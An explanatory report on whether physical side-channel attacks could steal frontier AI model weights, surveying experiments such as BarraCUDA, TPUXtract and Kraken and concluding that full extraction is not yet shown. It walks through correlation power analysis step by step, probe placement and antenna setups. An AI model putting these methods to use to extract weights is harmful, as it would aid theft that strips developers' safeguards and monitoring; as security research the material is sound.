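# Are hardware side channels a realistic route to stealing frontier AI model weights?

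## What are hardware side channels, and what would a thief have to take?

A hardware side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal from which an observer can infer the data a device is processing. Every chip's power draw, radio emissions and computing time vary slightly with the data it processes. In the 1990s, cryptographers began using such signals to recover secret keys from smart cards. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, still defines the term as an attack on a "physical cryptosystem", and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as exploitable signals.

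Researchers have since used the same methods against neural networks, where the secret is the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, make up a trained model. Weight theft matters most for frontier models, which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defines as models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

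### Weights and where they sit

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. The architecture fixes the number and type of layers and how they connect, and training then sets the weights. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function before passing the result to the next layer. These calculations run on an accelerator, a chip built for this kind of arithmetic, such as a data-center GPU. Multiplying and adding take up most of the running time, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026).

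The chip cannot produce a long sum in one step. It keeps a running total *z* and adds the products of weights *w* and inputs *x* as it goes:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · xᵢ + zᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0

Suppose the weights are 0.5, −2 and 3, and the inputs are 4, 1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results gives running totals of 2, 0 and 6. Anyone who knew the inputs and could read the totals could calculate the weights. The total fell by 2 when the input was 1, for example, so that weight must be −2. A physical signal gives only a faint, noisy indication of each total, so attackers use statistical methods such as correlation power analysis to combine many measurements and recover one weight.

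The weights start as a file on disk. When an operator starts the model, the server typically copies the file into host memory, the main processor's ordinary memory, and from there into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits inside the accelerator's package. The weights stay in HBM while the model is in service. For each calculation, the chip fetches a small batch of them into its on-chip memory and then into registers, the tiny stores next to the arithmetic units, where other weights soon replace them. AMD's MI355X accelerator has 288 GiB of HBM and can move data between that memory and the chip at a peak rate of 8 terabytes a second (AMD, 2026).

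An operator can encrypt the weights on disk. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that encrypt and isolate a workload, extends that protection to host memory and the path to the accelerator. But the arithmetic units still operate on unencrypted weights, so this encryption does not remove the signals the multiplication produces.

### How large a frontier model is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their leading models' parameter counts, which are effectively the number of weights. RAND could cite only an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes of storage. Better figures come from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

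One of the largest open-weight models is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and acknowledges that it trailed the strongest proprietary models at its release in July. The company's newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same model with further training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its size only as "3T-class". TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that its weights are also public. Nobody needs a side channel to obtain either model, but K3's exact parameter count makes it a useful reference point for closed models.

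2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits, and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Developers accept the lower precision because it saves memory. Kimi K3 comes mostly in a 4-bit format. AMD puts its file size at 1.56 terabytes, somewhat more than 1.4, because some weights remain at 16 bits and the 4-bit weights need extra scaling factors.

No single accelerator of this kind holds that much. AMD's engineers ran Kimi K3 on eight GPUs, using software that split most of the large matrices into eight slices and put a different slice of each matrix on each GPU. A few smaller components were copied in full to all eight, so each GPU held about 205 gigabytes (191 GiB), slightly more than an eighth of the model. A thief who copied everything in one GPU's memory would have part of every layer but almost no complete layers. Moonshot recommends 64 or more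 accelerators, and an even split across 64 would put about 24 gigabytes on each.

The model also does not use all its weights at once. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that nearly all of its layers contain many separate sub-networks called experts. Each of these layers has 896 experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters per token, under 4 percent of the total. The other weights stay in memory unused for that token, so there are no multiplications involving them for an attacker to observe.

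### Observing, reading and disturbing

Some attacks record the physical signals a computation gives off, without interfering with it. In *BarraCUDA*, for example, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) placed an electromagnetic probe over Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones, and recovered weights from the neural networks running on the boards.

A more direct approach is to connect to the memory, or to the wires that lead to it (the bus), and copy the stored bits. For *TEE.fail*, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology fitted an interposer. SecurityWeek explained that this small circuit goes between a server's processor and its memory and captures the traffic. Because the bus carries the exact bits, an attacker needs to record them only once if the operator has not encrypted them. Determining a single weight from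 emissions may take thousands or millions of recordings, since each gives only a statistical hint.

A fault attack makes the hardware compute or store a wrong value. The standard example is Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) sketches an attack in which a malicious prompt triggers a software bug, the bug causes rapid access to the memory rows beside the weights, and the corrupted weights make the model misclassify objects.

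Definitions of side-channel attacks vary. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) counts fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack, since disturbing a chip can also make it leak information. Keeping faults separate is clearer when discussing theft, because flipping bits in a model's weights damages the model on someone else's machine without giving the attacker a copy.

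### Where the attacker stands

Cloud providers often let several customers share one machine. Without physical access to it, a hostile tenant can run a program that times itself and infer what a neighbour is doing from changes in the program's speed. The shared cache gives such clues, and so do the delays when a GPU switches between customers. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack called *Leaky DNN* that recovered the layer dimensions of another customer's network from those switching delays. A laboratory that reserves whole machines for its own models keeps other tenants off them, so an attacker would first have to gain access to one by other means.

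A person within metres of the machine, such as a contractor in the data hall or someone behind a partition wall, could try to pick up its emissions with an antenna, which engineers call a far-field measurement. The signal weakens with distance, and emissions from one accelerator mix with those of others nearby. Published classifications of attackers tend to omit this case. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers from remote users up to those with full physical access, and Mohammadi and colleagues divide them into remote and physical. This case should be a separate category for a guarded data center, because far more people can walk past a rack than can dismantle a server unnoticed.

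An attacker who can open the machine can take the best measurements, by holding a probe at the chip's surface (the near field), tapping the power supply or fitting an interposer. Horvath and colleagues assume this degree of access throughout. The assumption is reasonable for their targets, since anyone who buys a smart camera or a drone can open it. Nvidia acknowledged their findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. In a data center, technicians, repair staff and anyone who handles the servers before delivery have the same access.

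### What there is to steal

"Stealing the model" covers at least five different prizes, and experiments differ in which one they go after.

An exact copy matches the original bit for bit, so a thief would have to recover all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 without an error. A functional copy has different weights but performs about as well, which would be enough for most thieves. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements and counted the traces (recordings of the signal during one run) needed for each kind of copy. Exact recovery of even simple networks could take more than 150,000 traces, often many more, while a functional copy of an eight-layer image classifier took about 5,000.

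In VGG-11, one of the larger test models, the copy matched the original's accuracy of 92.78 percent even though the attack had recovered one of the last layers poorly. This happened because some weights in that layer only ever received zero as an input. Such a weight adds nothing to the running total, so the attack has nothing to measure and the weight's value doesn't affect the model's answers.

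The architecture is worth much less to a thief than the weights, because a thief who had only the architecture would still have to do all of the training. An engineer could memorise it, as RAND observes, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights. Moonshot's model card summarises Kimi K3's architecture in about twenty lines. A thief needs the architecture to run stolen weights, but may be able to work it out from their structure.

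Companies also adapt existing models for their own tasks by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Banerjee and colleagues include confidential adapters among the assets that attackers want. If the underlying model is open, the adapter may be the only secret in the system, and it can be a tiny fraction of the whole. Recovering it would be a real theft, but the thief would get only a specialised addition to a public model.

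The remaining target is the key that decrypts the weights. A key for AES, the most common cipher, can be as short as 16 bytes, roughly a hundred billion times smaller than Kimi K3's file. Side channels are far better suited to stealing something this small. In the same noise-free simulation, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key. But the key is useful only to a thief who also has the encrypted file, which is still terabytes long.

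Confusing these targets can make an attack look stronger than it was. Qaiss and colleagues note that researchers have used side channels to recover architectures in considerable detail, but only small numbers of weights, mostly from the early layers of small models. A claim that someone "extracted a neural network" from a GPU may therefore mean only that they recovered a list of its layers. It is also a mistake to count only an exact copy as success, because a copy with errors in many of its weights may work as well as the original. Similarly, an estimate of the time needed to extract trillions of weights one by one is little help in assessing an attacker who already has the encrypted file and needs only its 16-byte key.

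## How does a power or electromagnetic attack recover weights, and what has it recovered so far?

When more of a chip's bits switch between 0 and 1, the chip briefly draws slightly more power and emits slightly more electromagnetic radiation. Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses this difference to test guesses about a secret number, such as a weight. The attacker predicts how the power draw would vary for each value the weight could have, then keeps the value whose predictions best fit the recordings. The same method works on recordings from an electromagnetic probe, though some researchers then call it correlation electromagnetic analysis.

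The predictions use one of two simple models of power draw, Hamming weight or Hamming distance. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. The number 9 is 1001 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. When a register goes from 9 (1001) to 12 (1100), two bits change, so the distance is 2. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) associates Hamming weight with microcontrollers, the small processors inside household devices, and Hamming distance with more complex chips such as GPUs. Horvath and colleagues could use either model on the Jetson boards they attacked in *BarraCUDA*.

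### Testing guesses against the traces

The attacker has to know the network's architecture and the inputs it receives. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on many different inputs and record a trace for each.
2. Pick one weight and list every value it might have. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. For 16-bit weights, Horvath and colleagues considered only numbers between −5 and 5, where most trained weights lie, which left about 35,000 candidates.
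3. For each candidate and each input, calculate the running total that the chip would have produced.
4. Convert each total into a predicted Hamming weight, or into a Hamming distance from the previous total.
5. Compare the predictions with the traces at the moment when the chip stores that total.
6. Keep the candidate with the highest correlation, treat it as known, and move on to the next weight.

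Once the attacker has all the weights in a layer, they can calculate its outputs. Those are the inputs to the next layer, where the procedure starts again.

The comparison in step 5 uses Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²]

Here *h* is the prediction for one input, *t* is the measured signal for the same input, and the bar marks an average over all inputs. The result is 1 if predictions and measurements rise and fall exactly together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The result doesn't depend on the absolute level of the signal, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many volts correspond to one bit.

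Attacking the running totals makes the search manageable. Suppose nine 8-bit weights contribute to one output. An attacker who looked only at the final sum would have to guess all nine together, which gives 256⁹ combinations, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. An attacker who takes the totals in order tests 256 values nine times, or 2,304 in all. But each step relies on the earlier ones, and Qaiss and colleagues point out that a wrong weight can spoil the predictions for the weights that follow.

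### A worked example

Suppose the first weight of a neuron is 3, and the attacker knows only that it is a whole number from 1 to 5. The attacker feeds in 1, 3, 5 and 11 and records the signal each time. The running total starts at zero, so after the first multiplication it equals the weight times the input. With the true weight, the totals are 3, 9, 15 and 33, which are 11, 1001, 1111 and 100001 in binary. Their Hamming weights are 2, 2, 4 and 2.

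In this invented example, each 1 bit adds about ten units to the signal, and noise shifts each reading by a unit or two. The middle columns of the table show the Hamming weight that each guess predicts, and the bottom row shows the attacker's four readings.

| Guessed weight | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 11 | Correlation with the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 |
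| **3** | **2** | **2** | **4** | **2** | **0.99** |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | −0.24 |
| *Measured signal* | *21* | *19* | *41* | *22* | |

The readings have one clear peak, at input 5, and only a weight of 3 predicts a peak there. The attacker keeps 3.

The guesses 1, 2 and 4 share a row because doubling a whole number in binary adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of 1 bits unchanged. If the true weight had been 2, no number of traces would have separated it from 1 and 4 at this stage. The first weight is also difficult to recover on real chips. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) warns that its correlation may be unreliable and recommends attacking the first two weights of a group together.

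Now suppose that the second weight is 2 and that its inputs in the same four runs are 3, 1, 2 and 5. The attacker already knows that the totals so far are 3, 9, 15 and 33. The correct guess turns them into 9, 11, 19 and 43, which changes 2, 1, 3 and 2 bits. A guess of 1 gives 6, 10, 17 and 38, which changes 2, 2, 4 and 3 bits. If the signal followed the Hamming distance perfectly, the correct guess would score 1.00, and the guesses 1, 3, 4 and 5 would score 0.85, 0.43, 0.82 and 0.

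The values 1, 2 and 4 no longer tie, because the total they add to is no longer zero. But 0.85 is close enough to 1 that a little noise in four readings could put the wrong guess ahead. Taking more readings fixes this by averaging out the noise, but if the correlation for the right guess is ten times weaker, the attacker needs roughly a hundred times as many readings.

### Finding the right moment

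Much of the work in practice is finding the few samples that depend on a particular weight, a step the example leaves out. A single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of samples. The attacker also has to know the order in which the chip adds up the products, because that order determines which running totals it computes.

In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues solved both problems on their own device. Nvidia does not publish the source code of TensorRT, the software that ran their networks, so they used an Nvidia tool to turn the compiled program into readable machine instructions. They worked out from these how the chip computed its sums.

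They then loaded networks with weights they had chosen and recorded two sets of traces, one with every weight fixed and one in which a single weight took a new random value each time. Wherever the two sets differed by more than chance would explain (a *t*-statistic above 4.5), the signal depended on that weight. The test took about 30,000 traces for the first weight of a layer, and it also helped them decide where to put the probe.

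An attack fails if the order of the sums is unpredictable. *BlackJack* (2023) describes a defence for small devices that shuffles the order of the multiplications. Weights recovered from one shuffled network produced a copy with only 11.7 percent accuracy.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

In *CSI Neural Network*, released in 2018 and presented at USENIX Security in 2019, Batina and colleagues attacked two microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. These chips do multiplications one at a time, so little else is happening when a given total changes. They recovered weights to a precision of about 0.01. They also identified the activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, by how long each took, and counted layers and neurons from patterns in the signal.

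The networks were small. The 2021 survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* lists their training data as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). According to *BlackJack*, the reconstructed networks lost less than 1 percent of their accuracy, so they were functional copies. Batina and colleagues reported practical results on both chips, but *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists weight extraction on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

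Over the next few years, researchers extended the method to FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can rewire. Most of these targets ran slowly. In Horvath and colleagues' comparison for BarraCUDA, two of the FPGA targets ran at 25 MHz and one at 24 MHz, and the fastest target with a published clock speed ran at 320 MHz. According to Kurian and colleagues, an FPGA attack by Gongye, Luo, Xu and Fei recovered the weights of the first two layers of an image classifier. On GPUs, researchers had used physical side channels to recover architectures but not weights.

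GPUs are harder to attack because they run many calculations at once. A GPU runs hundreds of threads (parallel streams of instructions) at close to a billion cycles a second. The attacker wants to see one running total change, but many others change at the same instant.

### BarraCUDA

Horvath and colleagues attacked two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with an external fan, and sampled the signal from a near-field probe ten billion times a second. On the Jetson Nano, they put the probe between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit, where the signal was as good as over the chip and easier to find. On the Orin Nano, the probe picked up nothing useful from the chip's surface but detected the GPU's activity at nearby capacitors.

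The attack targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier used in real products and research, and started from the input side. On the Jetson Nano, it recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, stored as 16-bit numbers, with at most 20 million traces per parameter. On the Orin Nano, it recovered 316 parameters from the first layer, stored as 8-bit integers. These took 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

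Some sources give other trace counts because the experiment changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from December 2023, Horvath and colleagues collected 15 million traces over ten days from a network with just two layers of five weights each. The EfficientNet-B0 figures come from the later version. Horvath and colleagues presented the work at USENIX Security in August 2025.

An attacker records the traces once, with random inputs, and reuses them for each weight in turn. This still requires a lot of data. A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano contained 400,000 samples, so 20 million complete traces would contain 8 trillion samples, while the 9,564 parameters the attack extracted fit into 20 kilobytes.

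Horvath and colleagues used a real model's architecture but filled it with random numbers instead of trained weights, as Qaiss and colleagues confirmed with them. Random weights are adequate for testing whether a GPU leaks the value of a number in a register. The results are weaker evidence about the theft of a working model, because trained networks pass different values from layer to layer, and the attack depends on how much those values vary. The experiment also could not show whether a copy would work, since a randomly filled network has no useful accuracy to reproduce.

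The attack stopped at one layer on the Orin Nano because of how the chip handles 8-bit weights. A single instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all the products to a running total. The first layer of the test network received one channel of input, so only one unknown weight affected each total. In deeper layers, four unknown weights affect each total and the attacker has to guess them together, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion.

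Horvath and colleagues suggest two ways around this, both of which make three of the four inputs zero so that only one weight contributes. An attacker could collect many more traces and keep the ones in which the inputs happen to be zero. Fewer traces are wasted if the network uses ReLU, a common activation function that turns every negative number into zero. Alternatively, the attacker could choose the network's inputs so that zeros appear in the right places. Horvath and colleagues did this successfully for a single fully connected layer with 784 inputs, which again took about 300,000 traces on average. They left open whether anyone can control the values deep inside a network so precisely.

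They estimated that extracting the full model, which has millions of parameters, would take more computing power than they had, but no more than a company or a state could afford. They also expected deeper layers to need the same number of traces, which Qaiss and colleagues have since disputed based on simulations.

### TPUXtract

Kurian and colleagues attacked a different kind of accelerator, Google's Edge TPU, on a Coral development board. Their attack recovered the architecture of large, realistic networks very accurately, which is why it appears in discussions of model theft. It recovered none of the weights, which they list as a limitation.

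They too removed the heatsink and fan. Google does not disclose how the chip works inside, so they first scanned its surface in a grid of 100 squares. The strongest signal was at 500 MHz, which they took to be the clock frequency. They fixed the probe over the square where that signal was strongest.

The attack uses the same correlation coefficient as CPA but compares the victim's trace with other recordings instead of calculated bit counts. For each layer, Kurian and colleagues listed 5,528 possible configurations of settings such as the layer's type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function. They ran every configuration on the same kind of chip as the victim's and recorded one trace of each. The best match to the victim's trace identified the layer and showed where it ended. They then fixed that layer before moving to the next, because a layer's signal depends on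 the size of the data it receives from earlier layers.

The attack took about three hours per layer. Across 18 published models with between 28 and 242 layers, including ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3, it identified the settings with an average accuracy of 99.91 percent. The mistakes were minor. For instance, it estimated 963 nodes for a MobileNet V2 layer that had 965.

Recovering the architecture took only one trace per configuration because a layer's settings change the length and shape of thousands of samples. BarraCUDA needed hundreds of thousands or millions of traces to recover weights because a different weight changes only a few bits, for an instant, in a chip that is busy with other calculations. A high score for recovering architecture is therefore weak evidence of how easily the same chip would leak its weights.

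The attacker in this experiment also had a good deal of control. They could run their own models on the device and choose the inputs to the victim's model. Some networks have shortcuts, where a layer receives data from an earlier layer as well as from the one just before it. To find where a shortcut started, Kurian and colleagues set weights in the victim's model to zero and watched for a drop in the signal. They did not show how a real attacker would change those weights. The method failed for one type of shortcut, and they assumed that an attacker would guess the connection correctly.

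### Kraken in the near field

BarraCUDA attacked calculations on a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models run mostly on Tensor Cores, separate circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in a single instruction. In *Kraken*, released in March 2026, Horvath and colleagues extracted weights from Tensor Cores for the first time.

They again used a Jetson Orin Nano, but ran it at 920 MHz instead of the 625 MHz used in BarraCUDA. The chip sits upside down in its package with the silicon exposed, and silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they could photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. They found the blocks that do the calculations and put the probe there instead of searching the whole surface.

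The network had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, which had 32 kernels of nine 8-bit weights each. They did not report extracting the second layer.

A Tensor Core instruction can combine up to 16 weights in each result, and 16 unknown 8-bit weights are far too many to guess at once. In this network, the instruction loaded only four weights from each kernel. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four matching inputs to zero, so only one weight affected the result, and it had 256 possible values. An attacker who couldn't control the inputs would have to guess all four weights together, which Horvath and colleagues expected to take more traces.

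#### Adding up the warp

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally carry out the same instruction at the same time. BarraCUDA's power model predicted the bit changes caused by only one thread, so the activity of the other 31 counted as noise.

Much of that supposed noise depends on the same weight. In the instruction that Horvath and colleagues analysed, the chip multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs simultaneously. Their warp-level model adds up the predicted bit changes for all 16:

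P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

HD is the Hamming distance, and each pair contains the values of one running total before and after the instruction. The attacker correlates this sum, rather than the prediction for a single total, with the trace.

If the chip in the worked example had multiplied the first weight by 1, 3, 5 and 11 at the same moment, the attacker would have got one reading for all four calculations. The attacker would predict a total of 10 changed bits if the weight were 3, 14 if it were 5 and 8 if it were 1. They would then repeat this with other sets of inputs and look for the guess whose predicted totals rise and fall with the readings. This way, all four calculations contribute to the signal, where previously three of them would have hidden the fourth.

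With this model, Horvath and colleagues needed an average of either 300,000 or 100,000 traces per weight; their paper gives both figures in the same paragraph. They contrast this with the millions that BarraCUDA required, but the improvement is hard to measure because BarraCUDA also averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, although with simpler circuits and a slower clock.

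#### Combining several moments

A network uses the same weight many times during one run, because a kernel moves across the whole image. Each use gives the attacker another leak in the same trace. Horvath and colleagues took the samples from two such moments, *tₓ* and *tᵧ*, and merged them into one:

t = (tₓ + tᵧ)²

They also added the two warp-level predictions together and calculated the correlation between the merged prediction and the merged sample. Squaring the sum worked best in their tests. The same procedure works for three or more moments.

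Kraken combines several moments from each trace, which cryptographers call a higher-order attack. They developed it to defeat masking, a defence that splits a secret into random parts so that no single moment in a trace reveals it. The weights in Kraken were not masked, so one moment would have been enough, but combining moments reduced the number of traces needed.

In one example, combining three leaks ranked the correct value of the first kernel's eighth weight above all other candidates after about 10,000 traces. That is the lowest count in the paper, and other weights may need more. A probe in any one position picks up only some of the leaks, and Horvath and colleagues found that a good position mattered more than combining leaks.

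### Kraken at a distance of one metre

The experiments described so far all put a probe on or next to an exposed circuit. Horvath and colleagues also tried to detect weights in the far field, using an antenna and leaving the hardware unmodified. Of the published tests, this one comes closest to the theft of a language model from a working GPU.

The GPU was an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful desktop card, and the model was Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight language model from Meta. The antenna stood either 25 centimetres from the chip, with the computer's glass panel removed, or 100 centimetres away with glass in between. By the standard antenna formula, the far field of a source as small as the chip begins after about one centimetre. Horvath and colleagues caution that other parts of the card may also radiate, which would move that boundary.

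The GPU's core clock emits a steady radio wave at 2,565 MHz, and the GPU's calculations slightly change the strength of that wave, much as speech does in an AM broadcast. The researchers tuned a software-defined radio to this frequency to remove the steady wave and keep the variations. The GPU's memory emitted a much stronger signal at its own frequency, but they expected the core clock's signal to carry more information about individual weights.

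The radio took 4 million samples a second, or about one for every 640 cycles at the GPU's clock speed, so each sample blurred many operations together. The equipment in the near-field test took more than 20 samples per cycle.

Each token the model generated was easy to see in the signal as a separate block of activity, and larger batches of inputs took noticeably longer. To check whether the signal also depended on the weights, Horvath and colleagues compared runs with a fixed weight and runs with a random one, as in BarraCUDA. With 300,000 traces, they found a statistical difference between the two at a distance of 25 centimetres. In these tests they gave the GPU a batch of 32 or 128 copies of the same input so that it repeated the same calculation many times, which a commercial service would not normally do.

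#### Three weights

For the extraction test, they put the antenna 100 centimetres away, behind the glass. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 different inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input to suppress noise.

In this model, each result of a Tensor Core instruction combines eight weights. Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them, and searched for the eighth. They excluded values too large or too small to occur in the model's first layer, which left 5,106 candidates. They did this once in each of the query, key and value matrices, which a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another.

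They reported the results as key ranks, a measure from cryptography. The attacker sorts all the candidates by correlation, and the key rank is the number of wrong values ranked above the true one. It was 0 for the weight in the query matrix, 4 for the one in the key matrix and 11 for the one in the value matrix, so the attack identified one of the three weights correctly. For the other two, the true value was in the top quarter of a percent of the list, which random noise would be unlikely to produce.

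That is good evidence that the signal carries information about weights, but it falls far short of recovering them. Researchers can state the correct value's rank only because they already know that value. A thief who took the top candidate each time would have been wrong two times out of three, and each error would also affect the calculation of later weights.

Assuming that the attacker knows the other seven weights is also a large concession. Horvath and colleagues describe a way to avoid this assumption. If the attacker can hold the combined contribution of those seven weights constant, it becomes a single unknown number of at most 32 bits, which the attacker guesses together with the target weight. This means testing up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for every weight.

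Holding that contribution constant is difficult in a language model. The user supplies text, and the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication. An attacker can't set some of those numbers to zero, as in the near-field test, or change one without changing the others. Horvath and colleagues suggest that doing so might require using a laser to cause faults in the chip, which takes access to the chip and, they add, may not be very practical.

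The intended target was LoRA, a popular type of adapter, and not a complete model. Targeting an adapter would also make near-field theft easier. But the three weights in the test came from Llama's own published matrices, and nobody has yet shown that an adapter can be recovered this way.

The researchers conclude that the leak exists in the far field but that exploiting it "is not yet practical". With the antenna at 25 centimetres and without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million at the greater distance. They expected more traces to improve the results.

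More recent work on language models has targeted users' data. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a near-field probe on a Raspberry Pi 5 running the same Llama model. With the help of the model's public weights, they recovered words that the model generated and the gist of users' prompts.

### What each attack obtained

The table compares these results with the five prizes: an exact copy, a functional copy, the architecture, an adapter and the decryption key. Only the attack on microcontrollers produced a working copy of a trained network. The GPU attacks recovered individual weights exactly, but too few to make a model.

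| Attack | Chip and network | Access | Traces | What it recovered | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI-NN (Batina and colleagues) | 8-bit AVR and 32-bit ARM microcontrollers; small image classifiers | Near field | Few for the architecture, many for the weights | Layers, neurons, activation functions, and weights to about 0.01 | Architecture and functional copy |
| BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues) | Jetson Nano; EfficientNet-B0 with random 16-bit weights | Near field, heatsink removed | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers | None; a fragment of an exact copy |
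| BarraCUDA (Horvath and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano; EfficientNet-B0 with random 8-bit weights | Near field, heatsink removed | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 parameters in one layer | None; a fragment of an exact copy |
| TPUXtract (Kurian and colleagues) | Google Edge TPU; 18 published models | Near field, heatsink removed | One per configuration, about 5,500 configurations per layer | Layer settings, 99.91 percent correct | Architecture |
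| Kraken, near field (Horvath and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano with Tensor Cores; two-layer network | Near field, exposed chip, chosen inputs | 100,000 or 300,000 on average; about 10,000 for one weight | All 288 weights of the first layer | None; one layer of an exact copy |
| Kraken, far field (Horvath and colleagues) | RTX 4090; Llama 3.2 1B | Antenna at 100 cm, behind glass | 2 million | One of three weights, with seven others assumed known each time | None |

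## Would these attacks work on a model of frontier size?

No published side-channel attack has recovered every layer of a trained network from a GPU. BarraCUDA stopped after two layers and Kraken after one, so any answer about frontier models must rest on simulation and arithmetic. Qaiss and colleagues published the most thorough simulation in November 2026. Three of its eight authors also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken, so its pessimistic conclusion about these attacks comes partly from people who developed them.

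### Perfect measurements of three small networks

Qaiss and colleagues started from trained image classifiers whose weights they knew. For each input image, they calculated the running totals and used the Hamming weight of each total, or its Hamming distance from the previous one, to form a trace. These traces contained no noise, no signals from parallel threads and no timing errors, so any remaining difficulty came from the networks themselves. The simulated attacker knew the architecture and ran ordinary CPA, one weight and one layer at a time, so any wrong weight was used in the calculations for later weights.

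The main test network had eight layers and about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Recovering an AES key takes fewer than ten perfect traces. With 150,000 such traces, the attack on this network recovered the first layer perfectly but left errors in several deeper layers, so it never produced an exact copy.

A functional copy took far fewer traces. Matching the original's accuracy took 5,000 with the Hamming-distance model and 20,000 with the Hamming-weight model. The table gives the Hamming-distance results for all three networks.

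| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Perfect traces for a functional copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45 percent | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78 percent | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59 percent | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers. The attack on ResNet-18 still failed in the second-to-last layer with 200,000 traces. Depth therefore seems to affect the attack much more than the number of weights does.

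Some errors were easy to repair. At 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the copy of the small network suddenly became less accurate because the attack had reversed the sign of all the weights leading to one of its ten outputs. When every input is zero or positive, a set of weights and the same weights with their signs reversed produce almost identical patterns of bit changes. An attacker with a few labelled images can find the category that the copy always gets wrong and flip the signs back.

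### Rounding makes neighbouring weights look the same

A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant decimal digits, so the gap between consecutive numbers widens as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the true weight is 0.75 and the input is 1. The next possible weight is about 0.7505. If the running total is 0.125, the two guesses give new totals of 0.875 and 0.8755. The chip can store both numbers, and their bits differ, so a trace can help separate the guesses.

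Now suppose the running total is 8. The exact sums are 8.75 and 8.7505, but the chip can't store 8.7505 and rounds it to 8.75. Both guesses now give the same bits, so no measurement of that total, however precise, can tell them apart. In fact, 17 neighbouring weights, from about 0.746 to 0.754, all give 8.75.

The attacker needs other inputs for which the earlier total is small compared with the product the chip adds to it. Such inputs become rare in long sums because the total tends to grow. Qaiss and colleagues found that, for the second weight in a sum, the true weight and a nearby value gave the same total about half the time. Near the end of a long sum, this happened almost every time. A single kernel in VGG-11 or ResNet-18 can contain 4,608 weights.

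The same rounding makes functional copies possible. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the error vanished from more than 80 percent of the totals within a few additions. ReLU also removes an error whenever the correct and incorrect totals are both negative. An attacker often can't determine the last digits of a weight, but the model's output rarely depends on them.

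Rounding may be a smaller obstacle on the hardware that runs language models. In the test on Llama, Horvath and colleagues found that the GPU multiplied 16-bit weights but kept the totals as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, enough to distinguish the guesses in this example. By contrast, Qaiss and colleagues did all their calculations in 16 bits.

### Data vary less in deeper layers

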